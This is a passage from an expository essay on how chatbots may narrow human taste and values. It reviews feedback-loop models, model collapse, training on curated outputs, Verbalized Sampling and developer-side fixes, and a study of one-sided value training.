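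Two numbers control how strong this effect is. The model multiplies each user's stated confidence by λ₁, and each user multiplies the model's by λ₂. A value of 0 means ignoring the other side, and 1 means taking its confidence at face value. If the model's confidence rises by one unit, each user's rises by λ₂. Once all the users have reported back, the model's confidence has risen by a further

(N − 1)λ₁λ₂

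where N counts the users and the model together. If this product is below 1, each echo is weaker than the last, and everyone's estimate converges on the true value. If it is above 1, the echoes grow, and the probability of converging on the true value is zero.

With 100 users, one model, and λ₁ and λ₂ both at 0.1, the product is 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, exactly the threshold. Old evidence returns at full strength on every round trip, so the users become overconfident, but new measurements still bring them to the truth. If both values rise to 0.2, the product is 4. Each round trip then multiplies the recycled confidence by four, so after five trips it has grown 1,024-fold. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so those from the first round trip keep about three-quarters of the total weight, however many come later.

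The resulting "false" belief may be nearly right. In the second example, the formulas give a typical error of about 6% of the noise in a single measurement, because the early reports pool hundreds of measurements. But the group can no longer correct the error, and it would be larger if the early users shared a bias, which averaging doesn't remove.

In a footnote, Qiu and colleagues warn against concluding from the theorem that lock-in is almost certain for a chatbot with millions of users. The theorem's product does grow with the number of users, but people tend to trust each opinion less as the group gets larger. A poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends.

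That caveat could change the result. If the model averages its users' opinions instead of adding them up, λ₁ falls to 1/(N − 1), the number of users cancels out, and the product is λ₂. The echoes then grow only if users trust the model more than its stated confidence warrants. Nobody has measured λ₁ or λ₂ for a real chatbot, so we don't know whether real chatbots exceed the threshold. The theorem also leaves out fact-checking and knowledge that models gain from sources other than people, both of which Qiu and colleagues list as forces against lock-in.

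### A simulation and a year of chat logs

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the process in ordinary language. They had GPT-4.1-Nano play 100 people with opinions taken from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, on topics such as whether population decline is good for future generations. Another copy of the model played an authority, which read everyone's opinions and broadcast a summary. The agents then updated their opinions according to how much they had been told to trust the authority. GPT-4.1 placed each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1.

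On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. Opinions on Ruth Bader Ginsburg's legacy started out divided, with an average near 0.5, and had gathered around 0.9 after 200 rounds.

The formal model doesn't predict this move to the extremes. Its users average their estimates, so a divided group should settle somewhere in the middle. The language model probably caused the shift, perhaps by favoring one side or restating opinions more strongly each time. Since the same language model played every agent and the authority, any such tendency would have affected all of them. The agents also received no new evidence. The simulation shows that a loop of this kind can produce agreement, but it is weak evidence about how people would behave.

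Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with GPT models over a year. They extracted the ideas in users' messages, arranged them in a tree from general to specific, and measured how far apart in the tree two randomly chosen ideas tended to be. The main analysis covered the 2.5% of ideas most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

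The researchers first checked whether users' ideas became less varied over time. The variety of users' value-related ideas fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users, and both trends were statistically significant. When the researchers counted all ideas instead, variety fell in both groups. They suggest that users may have moved some kinds of work from one model to the other, but say this wouldn't explain the large difference in value-related ideas.

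Next, they looked for sudden changes in the trend when OpenAI replaced one model version with another. Most other influences change gradually, so a sharp bend on the day of an update suggests that the update caused it. On the main measure, variety turned downward at all three updates in the data. The evidence for the last GPT-3.5 update is weak, because only two of six measures fell significantly and one rose. In a separate analysis of the most active 1% of users, all six measures fell after updates, but only two did so significantly.

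Even a clear bend wouldn't show that users' ideas had returned to them through training, because a new version may be better at some tasks and people may start asking for those more often. Qiu and colleagues didn't know whether OpenAI had trained on these conversations, so they assume instead that WildChat users resemble ChatGPT users in general. They call the evidence "early-stage" and say they aren't certain why the drops occurred. One test they propose would use a browser extension to alter chatbots' replies for randomly chosen users, which would separate the effect of the replies from everything else that changes on the day of an update.

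### Can people be wrong about their own taste?

The theorem concerns beliefs about a quantity with a true value, so its main conclusion, that people end up wrong, doesn't carry over to taste. If a reader comes to prefer plain prose after years of chatbot answers, there is no correct preference that they missed.

The double counting can still apply to beliefs about other people's taste. An advertising copywriter wants to know which line customers will like, and that question has an answer. Suppose the copywriter treats a model's suggested line as independent evidence of what is popular and uses it in an advertisement. The advertisement then enters the training data as another sign that the line is popular. Copywriters could become very confident that customers like comparisons to rivers even though no one has asked the customers.

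The theorem applies to people's tastes only by analogy. We could replace the single true value with a separate taste for each user and keep the rest of the arithmetic. Above the threshold, the model's weight would then grow until each person's original taste hardly counted, and everyone would end up close to an average of the group's early tastes. But this assumes that people revise their tastes the way they revise an estimate, giving more weight to a source that sounds more confident. Growing fond or tired of a style through exposure isn't an inference from evidence.

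### What if people with unusual tastes stop using the model?

A second formal model, in *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023), leads to a more hopeful conclusion. It assumes that each person wants a particular result, such as an abstract of a certain length. They can accept the AI's default, spend effort explaining what they want, or do the work themselves, which takes a fixed amount of effort. The loss from an unsuitable result equals the square of its distance from what the person wanted.

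People with common tastes accept the model's default output because it is close enough to what they want. People with less common tastes tell the model what they want, but only up to a point, because each further detail takes more effort. Those with the most unusual tastes work without the model. The people whose work changes most are therefore those in the middle, whose tastes are just ordinary enough that they put up with the default.

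Castro and colleagues then train each new model on everyone's latest work. If nobody can work alone, variety tends to shrink from one generation to the next. In their standard example, more than 60% of results are exactly the default in every generation. Variety shrinks because people sensibly save effort, which removes some of their taste from the data that the next model learns from. Training errors are not a cause, because the AI in this theory learns the distribution of its data perfectly.

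The outcome changes when people can stop using the model. As the model's range narrows, getting an unusual result from it takes more effort, until people with unusual tastes find it easier to work without it. Their work then enters the training data and widens the next model's range. Some of them return to the model, and the narrowing starts again. Castro and colleagues prove that variety may rise and fall this way but always stays above some positive minimum.

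The minimum depends on how much effort it takes to work without AI. If tastes follow a bell curve and distance is measured in standard deviations, about 16% of people would rather work without AI than accept a completely uniform default when doing so takes 2 units of effort. At 10 units, fewer than 0.2% would. Most people can easily write a birthday message themselves, but someone who can't paint has no easy alternative to an image generator. Castro and colleagues therefore expect more homogenization in tasks that are hard to do without AI. They also warn that people with unusual tastes might lose the skill to work without it, which would weaken the recovery.

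The recovery also requires developers to collect the handmade work. Castro and colleagues assume that all of it enters the training data, and note that leaving some out would speed up the narrowing. Whose work is included can matter more than how much. In one simulation, people's actual tastes had a variance of 1. Adding work from people with the most unusual tastes kept the variance of results at 0.57, though it made up only 1% of each training set. Work from people with ordinary tastes kept it at only 0.05, even when it made up 50%.

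The two theories differ mainly in whether people change. Castro and colleagues assume that each person's taste stays fixed, while Qiu and colleagues let each person's belief move toward the model's. People with fixed tastes leave because they become less satisfied as the model narrows, but people whose tastes move toward the model's have less and less reason to leave. Castro and colleagues acknowledge that letting AI reshape people's tastes could make the narrowing worse.

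Existing evidence doesn't settle which assumption is closer to the truth. Podcasters' use of "delve" rose and then fell, which looks more like people rejecting a model's habit than coming to share it. But "delve" is one conspicuous word, and people may not notice subtler habits enough to reject them.

### Training on the results people pick

In both theories, the model learns from whatever its users report or produce. But people usually post online only the results they like. The image generator Midjourney, for example, shows four pictures for each request, and users ask for a larger version of their favorite. JourneyDB, a public dataset of Midjourney pictures, contains only these favorites.

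Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, show that training on such picks is a form of preference optimization, even if the developer never builds a reward model. Suppose people choose among very many results, and their chance of picking a result y is proportional to exp(r(y)), where r(y) is its reward. A new model that imitates the picks then produces each result with probability

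p₁(y) ∝ p₀(y) × exp(r(y))

where p₀ is the old model. After t rounds, the exponent is t × r(y). This is the formula for the optimum of RLHF with β = 1/t, so ten rounds of imitation have the same effect as RLHF with β = 0.1, which turns a 60/40 preference for plain prose into almost nothing but plain prose.

Ferbach and colleagues assume that a single reward describes everyone's choices. Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues (2026) drop this assumption in *Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse*. They prove that when two groups with different tastes take turns at random making the picks, the model can settle on a lasting mixture of both groups' favorites, roughly in proportion to how often each group chooses. The proof requires the groups' favorites to differ enough that neither group often picks the other's, and it applies only when each choice is among a large number of results.

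The number of options matters a great deal. The table applies both papers' selection rules to plain and ornate prose, starting from an even split. In the first two rows, each person picks plain prose over ornate prose 60% of the time. In the other rows, 60% of people always pick plain prose when both are offered, and the other 40% always pick ornate prose.

| Who picks | Options shown | Plain prose after ten rounds | Plain prose in the long run |
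|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone has a slight preference | 2 | 89% | 100% |
| Everyone has a slight preference | Very many | 98% | 100% |
| Two groups with firm tastes | 2 | 89% | 100% |
| Two groups with firm tastes | 4 | 68% | 68% |
| Two groups with firm tastes | Very many | 60% | 60% |

With only two options, firm minority tastes disappear just as surely as slight preferences do. Once ornate prose is rare, most pairs contain none, so the people who like it usually can't choose it. More options give them a better chance of finding some. In this simple version, a minority taste survives only if the group's share of the picks is greater than 1 divided by the number of options. With four options, as on Midjourney, the group needs more than 25%.

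These calculations assume that developers train only on picks and that people pick by taste. But a Midjourney user may choose a picture because it is the only one that fits the request.

Selection can reduce variety even when nobody selects for a particular kind of content. Ferbach and colleagues trained an image generator on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes such as planes and cats. They then repeatedly retrained it on its own pictures, favoring those that a classifier recognized with the most confidence. The selection rule didn't refer to class, but some classes are easier to recognize than others, and the mix became increasingly uneven. When two-thirds of the training data were real pictures, the classes stayed roughly balanced, although the classifier's average confidence still rose.

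A poor choice of standard can make matters worse. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines developers who keep only the synthetic examples that resemble their own real data. If those data cover only part of the range, the filter removes rare but valid examples and speeds up the loss of variety. The paper is concerned with settings such as hospitals that can't share records, but an aesthetic filter trained on a few hundred people's ratings could plausibly have the same effect on pictures.

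### When people's tastes drift as well

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) combines both return paths. In each round, users pick their favorites from the model's outputs, the developer retrains the model on those picks, and the users' shared preference moves a little toward what the new model produces.

When the developer trains only on the picks, any result can become the permanent winner if it starts with a large enough advantage in both the model's output and the users' preference. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in". The model then produces only the winner and users' preferences match it exactly, so nothing pushes either to change.

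With enough data from a fixed outside source, the process has only one stable outcome and reaches it from any starting point. The proof guarantees this only when picks make up an extremely small share of the training data. When users choose fairly loosely (a sharpness setting of 1), the formula requires a share below 0.3%.

Experiments suggest that the real limit is far higher. Wei and colleagues also used CIFAR-10, with a formula in place of users. When training started with a preference for planes and used only the pictures the formula picked, the share of planes rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. When it started with a preference for cats, the model moved toward cats. When real pictures made up 90% of the training data, the classes stayed close to balanced with either starting preference. With 50% real pictures, the four classes the researchers were trying to protect each made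 up 6% to 8% of the output, compared with 10% in a balanced set.

In this setup, synthetic data at about the share that Visokay and colleagues found on the web would not cause lock-in. The experiments provide little evidence about changing tastes, though, because the users' preference moved only 1% of the way toward the model's output in each round, or at most about 18% over 20 rounds. The selection of pictures therefore accounted for most of the effect. Raising the drift rate made preferences move faster but did not change whether lock-in occurred.

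The outside data are also assumed to stay the same. Real developers keep collecting new human work, and some of the people who produce it use models or have picked up habits from them. If human work drifts toward the models' output, it becomes less useful as a counterweight, even if no model produced any of it.

### Does keeping the original data prevent collapse?

The wider debate about training on synthetic data concerns model collapse, in which models get worse as each generation trains on the output of the last. This can happen even if nobody selects outputs by preference. Each model trains on a limited sample of its predecessor's output, so rare material can drop out by chance, and later models can't recover it from the output they train on.

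Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, showed that the result depends on whether the old data is kept. They trained sequences of small language models on simple children's stories. Errors grew from one generation to the next when each model's output replaced the previous training set, but stayed level or fell when the researchers added the output to the existing data.

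They also proved a version of this result for simple linear models. If new data replace old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. If data accumulate, each new batch is a smaller share of the whole, and the error added in generation i is proportional to 1/i². The total error then stays bounded, because the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to about 1.64.

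Variety can shrink even when the error stays bounded. In a test with pictures of faces, accumulating data prevented the total collapse that replacing it caused, and the generator still produced both men and women. But it seemed to stop producing less common details such as glasses and accessories. This may be the more relevant result for taste, because unusual styles are also uncommon. The language test is less informative about human writing, since GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote even the original stories.

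Part of the debate is over what "model collapse" means. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one experiment, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth generation and then leveled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen at all, while Gerstgrasser and colleagues read the same graph as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising.

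Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues conclude that the predicted catastrophe is avoidable because developers don't throw away all their old data between models, but they consider the loss of rare material a real threat. Schaeffer and one other author also worked on the accumulation study, so the two papers aren't independent.

Other researchers are more worried. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) warns that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) points out that a model trained on accumulated data can still be worse than one trained only on real data. Both points are consistent with the bound, because a model can be worse than it would otherwise have been without continuing to get worse indefinitely.

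More recent theory focuses on the source of synthetic data rather than its amount. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026), a model can learn entirely from another model's output without collapsing, as long as that other model learns from stable sources. Collapse occurs when the chain of models it learns from leads back to models with no such source. *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems* (2026) also finds that real data counteract drift in networks of models.

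Developers already have a large, stable source of text that people wrote before chatbots existed, and continuing to train on it should protect most of what a base model knows. It does much less to keep a chatbot's usual answers varied, because post-training can remove most of a base model's variety, as it did with Olmo 3. A developer could therefore keep all of this text in its training data and still release an assistant that nearly always compares time to a river.

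## How easily could a narrowed taste be undone?

A model that nearly always compares time to a river may still be able to produce other images. If users can get them by rewording a request, or developers by changing how they train the model, the narrowing is reversible and does not amount to lock-in. A locked-in taste would persist even when people tried to change it.

### What users can do with a prompt

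The best-known technique for users is Verbalized Sampling, which Zhang and colleagues designed to get around typicality bias. It has four steps:

1. The user asks for several answers at once, usually five.
2. The user also asks the model to state how probable each answer is.
3. The user tells the model to sample at random, either from all possible answers or only from those with a probability below a limit such as 10%. A lower limit gives more unusual answers.
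4. The user picks an answer from the list or repeats the request to get more.

The method assumes that a narrowly trained model gives its most likely reply to any request. A request for one joke about coffee therefore gets the model's most likely joke, while a request for five jokes with probabilities gets a list that roughly reflects the range of jokes in the training data. In one check, Claude 4 Sonnet's stated probabilities for the US states closely matched how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. Direct requests for a state repeatedly produced the same few, such as California and Texas.

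Zhang and colleagues also asked for stories that open with the words "Without a goodbye". Three direct requests each produced a story about a woman called Elara who vanishes, leaving her side of the bed cold. Verbalized Sampling produced one story about an unexpected email from a friend, one about the last star going out, and one about a DJ who collapses mid-set.

Across poems, stories and jokes, the average embedding distance between answers given in lists of five was 1.6 to 2.1 times as large as between answers to direct requests. Each prompt had 30 listed answers, so about 86% of the compared pairs came from separate lists. The gain is therefore probably not due only to a model avoiding repetition within one list.

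People noticed the difference too. The table shows their average ratings of pairs of outputs, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | One answer per request | Plain list of answers | Verbalized Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, a plain list brought nearly all of the improvement. Asking for probabilities mattered more for poems and stories.

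The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, though less in larger models. Versions in which the model reasons first or answers over several turns raised quality in the larger models. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged the quality, and an AI judge may miss flaws that readers would notice.

Schaeffer and colleagues tried simpler changes on their 12 metaphor topics and 15 models. They rewrote the prompt in five ways, asking for a "creative" metaphor, one without clichés, one from an unexpected domain, the work of a poet known for startling imagery, or something other than what most models would say. Each version produced more varied metaphors than the original prompt in 80% to 92% of comparisons across topics and measures of variety. The poet prompt worked best, although it produced the shortest answers.

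The evidence that the new prompts produced more ideas is weaker. With the two strongest prompts, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could sort by idea. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4, which could be chance, and the share of answers that the model couldn't sort roughly doubled, to between 39% and 45%. Some of those answers may have contained new ideas, and others may have been obscure. Schaeffer and colleagues did not test quality. They found that differences between models grew less than differences among each model's own answers, so a user who switches models after trying the poet prompt may still see familiar images.

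### Why forbidding a habit can create another

Asking a model to avoid clichés works less well for characters' names. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde had 20 models write 44,782 stories in four languages for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026). With ordinary prompts, two characters picked at random from one model's stories had the same name 7.3% of the time on average. Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not reduce this figure and may have raised it slightly.

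One possible reason is that the models' clichés differ from human ones. "Elara" is among the models' most common names in all four languages, but none of their five most common English names is among the five most popular in the American registry. A model could therefore easily avoid names people find stale and still keep using "Elara".

The researchers next gave each model a list of its own 20 most frequent names and told it not to use them. The chance of a match fell to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining repetition involved new names that weren't on the lists. Google's Gemma 3, for example, named 44 characters Hemlock. The names also became stranger, and the share of English names that appear in the registry fell from 52% to 20%. Mozo Quesada and colleagues conclude that such lists move repetition to new names without removing it. The lists did lead models to repeat new names, but this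 conclusion is too harsh because total repetition fell by more than three-quarters.

The study's own method has the model write the story with blanks for the names, then uses Verbalized Sampling to propose five sets of names. This reduced repetition by 89%. When a program also kept a running count of names and rejected those that had become common, the reduction reached 95%, and 44% of the English names were still in the registry. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as an ordinary request. Three readers, one of whom co-wrote the study, showed no significant preference between these stories and the ordinary ones, but they reached a decision on only a few pairs.

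A user who asks for a single story can't keep the running count, because they don't know that thousands of others have just received one about Elara. The company that runs the model could keep it across all its users.

### Can prompts restore what training removed?

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", meaning by changing how people use a finished model. Their test was much narrower than this conclusion. They made the Olmo 3 Think models, which normally reason before they answer, skip the reasoning. The answers became no more varied on most tasks, and accuracy fell by 8% to 32% on the tests that a program could check. They did not try any prompts that ask for variety, and the results from prompting seem to contradict their conclusion.

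Zhang and colleagues tested one such prompt, Verbalized Sampling, at each stage of training, on poems by a 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model. The base model's variety score was 45.4%. With direct requests, the score fell to 20.8% after SFT and 10.8% after DPO, just under a quarter of the base model's score. With Verbalized Sampling, it stayed around 30%, about two-thirds of the base model's score.

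The experiments are compatible, even though the two conclusions conflict as written. Turning off a model's reasoning doesn't bring variety back, but a well-chosen prompt can restore much of it. About a third was still missing in the Tülu 3 test, so a weaker version of Karouzos and colleagues' claim could still be true. Smaller models also benefit less from Verbalized Sampling, and the Olmo models are a tenth the size of the Tülu 3 model. Full recovery isn't obviously desirable either, because some of a base model's variety consists of mistakes.

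### What developers can change

Soft preference learning, from Slocum and colleagues, changes the KL penalty. That penalty does two jobs at once. It discourages text that the starting model finds improbable, and it rewards the new model for spreading its probability over many answers. Ordinary RLHF and DPO give both jobs the same weight, β. Soft preference learning keeps β for the first job and uses a separate weight, α, for the second, which changes the optimum to

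π(y) ∝ π₀(y)^(β/α) × exp(r(y)/α)

Suppose again that 60% of raters prefer plain prose to ornate prose and that the two styles start out equally likely. With α and β both at 0.1, plain prose makes up 98% of outputs. Doubling α to 0.2 lowers its share to 88%, and setting α to 1 lowers it to 60%, which matches the raters' split.

The formula also suggests why quality suffers when α is high. If β is 0.1 and α is 1, the starting model's probabilities are raised to the power of only 0.1. A garbled answer that was a million times less likely than a good one under the starting model then becomes only about four times less likely, unless the reward model scores it lower. Slocum and colleagues found that quality eventually falls as α rises, and got the best results between the two extremes. The common alternative, raising the randomness of each word choice, lowers quality more and soon produces gibberish.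 On math, soft preference learning beat ordinary DPO only on hard problems.

GX-Chen and colleagues change the rewards and leave the penalty alone. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation, first identifies answers that are good enough, then gives the rarer ones a bonus. If two answers earn the same reward but one starts out 15 times as likely, the rarer one needs a bonus of β × ln 15 to match it, or about 0.27 when β is 0.1. With these bonuses, all the good answers are equally likely at the optimum. GX-Chen and colleagues report more variety with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules. For taste, the result depends heavily on where developers set the threshold for "good enough", because a style that most raters find slightly worse could fall below it and get no bonus.

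Other developers reward variety directly. *AI与人* (刘, 2026), an article in China's *Science and Technology Daily*, describes DARLING, a framework that researchers at Johns Hopkins University proposed in 2025. DARLING rewards a model for both the quality and the diversity of its answers, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning often rewards only correct ones. The article gives no figures for the effect on quality. In general, the risk to quality depends on how developers combine the two scores. If they add the scores, high diversity can offset poor quality, but if they multiply them, an answer that scores zero for quality earns no reward.

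The last approach is to fine-tune a model on examples that have the desired spread. Skobelev and colleagues showed with opinion surveys that about 3,000 human answers were enough to bring a model's variety close to people's. But training on too few examples can reduce variety. One small Qwen model started near the human level, but early in training its answers matched each other 2.2 times as often as people's do.

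A model that learns people's full range will also learn their weaker work. On programming problems, Skobelev and colleagues avoided this by using only solutions that had passed the tests, but no such test exists for short stories. Developers would have to choose stories that are good but not alike, and their own taste could narrow the selection.

Developers can also train a model to drop particular phrases. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite a method that suppresses about 90% of the phrases on its list and reduces quality by less than 1%. When they tested a version of Gemma trained this way, it avoided the listed names but repeatedly used new ones instead, much as happened when the list was in the prompt.

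### Would personalization help?

Personalization lets one model serve different tastes. A developer can learn each user's preferences from past choices, or users can describe what they like. 刘 reports that researchers advise people to tell a model about their cultural background or writing style.

One objection to personalization is that it would replace one shared echo chamber with many private ones. Suppose 60 readers like plain prose and 40 like ornate prose. A single model that writes plainly 98% of the time serves the readers who like ornate prose badly, but everyone sees an ornate passage occasionally. A perfectly personalized model would restore the 60/40 split across readers, but each reader would see only the style they prefer.

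The objection therefore concerns what each person sees, while the worry about homogenization concerns the whole population. Personalization would make it harder for any one taste to dominate, but it could also make each person's taste harder to change, since a reader who never sees ornate prose has little chance to start liking it. Occasionally giving users an answthat doesn't fit their profile, or letting them choose among several varied answers, would reduce this problem and let the developer see when someone's taste had changed.

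Personalization is also difficult in practice. People often rate the same answer differently on different days, so a profile built from a few clicks may record a passing mood. Personalization may also change only the style of an answer. A chatbot could tell one user briefly and another at length that time is a river, which would satisfy both users' preferences about style without adding a new idea.

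### Do people correct the habit themselves?

Culture might also recover without any change to the models, if people get tired of AI prose and stop imitating it. Nature's feature *Bland new world* (September 1, 2026) includes this more hopeful view. According to 刘's summary, Alberto Acerbi, a cognitive anthropologist at the University of Trento, points out that globalization has coincided with a fall in some large-scale measures of diversity, such as the number of languages, but new small-scale cultures keep emerging. 刘 adds that culture resists too much uniformity because people want to be distinctive. Many people now avoid words and sentence patterns that sound like AI, especially if they fear readers will think a machine wrote their work.

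Acerbi's example can support either side, because new subcultures keep appearing but a language that dies out rarely comes back. Overall variety could recover even if particular styles never came back.

The clearest measured decline is in the use of "delve". Podcast speakers eventually used it less than the researchers estimated they would have without ChatGPT, so they did more than return to their old habits. Avoiding the word had itself become a shared habit, and it may have led some people to drop a word they had always used.

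Less conspicuous words, such as "meticulous", didn't follow the same path in the podcasts. In the news, the words that models overuse became more common in most languages, though the figures end in 2024 and can't rule out a later decline. People can only deliberately avoid a habit they recognize, so this kind of correction will probably miss the subtler ones.

Nobody has yet shown whether new shared words replaced "delve". The podcast researchers tracked a list of words drawn from ChatGPT's edits, so their results can't show what speakers started saying instead. In the experiments with names, models that were forbidden to use a favorite name often replaced it with another favorite. To check whether people do the same, researchers would need to look for any word that spread among heavy chatbot users as "delve" declined.

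Broader measures show little sign of recovery so far. The texts that Sourati and colleagues tracked became less varied after ChatGPT's release. 刘 describes another study of more than 400,000 scientific articles, which found that after the release authors published more and their articles became more alike in content and style.

Fatigue may depend on how much similar text a person reads. Lee (2026), in *AI로 쓴 글은 왜 다 비슷할까*, imagines a contest judge reading 30 polished, complete proposals. After about ten, the judge tires of the same title structure and the same example in the third paragraph. Someone who read only one might admire it. Greater exposure could help explain why readers with graduate training in creative writing disliked recognizably AI-written passages much more than other readers did, though their training may matter more.

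Lee expects the ability to write differently to become more valuable than the ability to write well. That is plausible for contests, advertising and fiction, where standing out helps. It is much less likely for a leave request or a product manual, whose author gains little from an unusual style. Correction by readers would then protect variety in some kinds of writing but leave most everyday prose as it is.

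### Who can change the default?

All the methods for users require effort, and few people will ask for five answers with probabilities when one will do. There is no public figure for how many people change a chatbot's style settings, but only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses came from its Nerdy personality while that option was available. Some users may have chosen other personalities, so this figure may miss some of those who left the default. Still, it suggests that offering an alternative has much less effect than changing the default.

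Companies that run chatbots could make that change without any action from users. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a provider can add standing instructions to every conversation or reword requests before they reach the model. It can also limit these changes to requests where variety is useful. 刘 describes work by researchers at Meta and MIT in which the model first identifies the type of task, then chooses a suitable way to vary its answers. For an algebra problem, it might offer several methods that reach the same solution.

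Providers have shown that they can correct a habit once they notice it. OpenAI corrected its models' habit of mentioning goblins and, according to its chief executive, their use of em dashes. But both habits were visible in single answers. If a model gives a million people the same good metaphor about time, each of them sees it only once and has no reason to complain.

For the same reason, the usual ways of measuring quality give developers little incentive to act. Most ratings compare individual answers, which can improve while variety falls, as happened with the Olmo 3 models' stories. A company that made its answers more varied might even lose votes on a public leaderboard, while the benefit would go to readers who see many people's work. Companies thus face the same social dilemma that Doshi and Hauser described for writers.

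Developers have one commercial reason to want variety, because they use models to write training data. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each write 1,000 math problems, then fine-tuned three small Qwen models on them. The Qwen models' average accuracy on three math tests was 32.8% before this training. It fell to 30.6% with problems from direct requests but rose to 37.5% with problems from the best version of Verbalized Sampling. A developer could use this method for training data without changing its chatbot's usual answers, so better tools for producing variety won't necessarily reach the public.

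Providers replace models often, which gives them many chances to choose a different default. Two of the 15 models that Schaeffer and colleagues tested went out of service between the first round of data collection and a later check. So far, though, replacement has not made models much less repetitive. The models in their study were mostly newer than those in the original Hivemind study but repeated themselves about as much.

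## What can taste show about the lock-in of values?

The companies that run chatbots can change a model's favorite metaphor, and hardly anyone would object. A moral outlook might be much harder to change. The case for studying taste as a guide to the lock-in of values rests on four premises:

1. The same training shapes a generator's taste and the values its answers express.
2. Researchers can observe taste now, whereas they could confirm that values had locked in only when it was too late to help.
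3. A process that narrows taste will narrow values too.
4. Whatever keeps a narrowed taste in place would also keep narrowed values in place.

Without the last premise, the argument reaches only as far as narrowing.

### Do taste and values get the same training?

In one sense, findings about taste clearly apply to values too. The formula for the optimum of preference optimization applies equally to metaphors and opinions. Raters also judge whole answers, so a vote for a reply about grief is a vote for both its prose and whatever it implies about religion. The Olmo 3 Think models lost even more variety on PRISM's contested topics than on stories, although that measure doesn't count viewpoints.

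But the signals for taste and values can differ. Developers can write rules about how a chatbot should handle abortion or immigration, and they have little reason to write one about metaphors for time. A rule about a political topic might narrow the answers further, or it might require the model to present several positions. We therefore can't use the narrowing of a model's taste to estimate how far its values have narrowed.

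Researchers have already observed values too, by comparing models' answers with opinion polls and the World Values Survey. Taste is instead useful to study because it changes quickly and little is at stake. Podcasters' use of "delve" rose and fell while researchers were still measuring it, whereas moral views often take decades to shift. Researchers could also ask a thousand people to read ornate prose for a month without much worry, but they would struggle to justify showing people only one side of a moral dispute. However, because taste changes so much faster than values, it may be a poor guide to them.

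### Training a model toward one side of a value

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) provide the most direct evidence about values in *What Is Lost in Post-Training*. They trained models to favor one side of a disagreement and then asked them to take the other. They used CDEval, a set of questions about everyday decisions. Each question offers two reasonable actions that express opposite ends of one of six cultural values, such as collectivism and individualism. The researchers trained 12 copies of each model, one for each end of each value, and kept all the questions about work and family for testing.

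They measured each model's default, steerability and recognition. The default is the action a model picks when the question doesn't mention values. Steerability is whether the model picks the matching action both when told to follow one end of the value and when told to follow the other, so a model that always picks the same action scores zero. Recognition is whether the model can tell which action matches each end.

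The table shows average results for SFT on questions the models hadn't seen. The rows on everyday values are for Llama 3.1. The political questions come from Pew surveys, and the two sides are the majority positions of very liberal Democrats and very conservative Republicans. The defaults start at 50% because the averages combine copies trained in opposite directions. The last column shows the narrowed models' results after further training on recognition questions only.

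| Measure | Before training | After one-sided training | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday values: picks the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Everyday values: follows both sides on request | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Everyday values: recognizes both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Politics: picks the trained side by default | 50% | 93% | 90% |
| Politics: follows both sides on request | 46% | 31% | 66% |
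| Politics: recognizes both sides | 13% | 33% | 64% |

The models picked the trained side 99% of the time on questions about work and family, which were absent from the training, so they had not just memorized answers. Steerability also fell quickly, from 88% to 27% within the first 48 training steps.

This loss is more worrying than a narrow default, because a user who dislikes a default can ask for something else. After this training, the model gave the same answer whichever side the user requested.

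The effect is much weaker when models write their own answers. A language model rated how well these answers followed the requested side, from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. When Dierking and colleagues asked for the side that training had opposed, the average rating fell from 6.28 to 5.12, still above neutral. The models could still argue for a view that they would no longer choose when given two options. Most people use chatbots for written answers, so the drop from 88% to 0.9% probably exaggerates what users would notice.

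Recognition training restored steerability but left most of the default in place. This suggests that the models had failed to connect each value with the right action, and were not simply refusing. The political results don't fit this explanation well, because recognition rose during one-sided training while steerability fell. The recognition and steering questions also have similar wording, so practice on one may have helped directly with the other. Either way, a developer could undo most of the damage to steerability with a little extra training.

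The researchers also ran RLHF on preference data that contained disagreement. They labeled every training question for one side, then reversed the labels on a random 25% or 45% of the questions. With 25% reversed, the reward models still favored the majority side on at least 90% of new questions about familiar topics. The models had learned the majority's value as a general rule and treated the reversed labels as noise.

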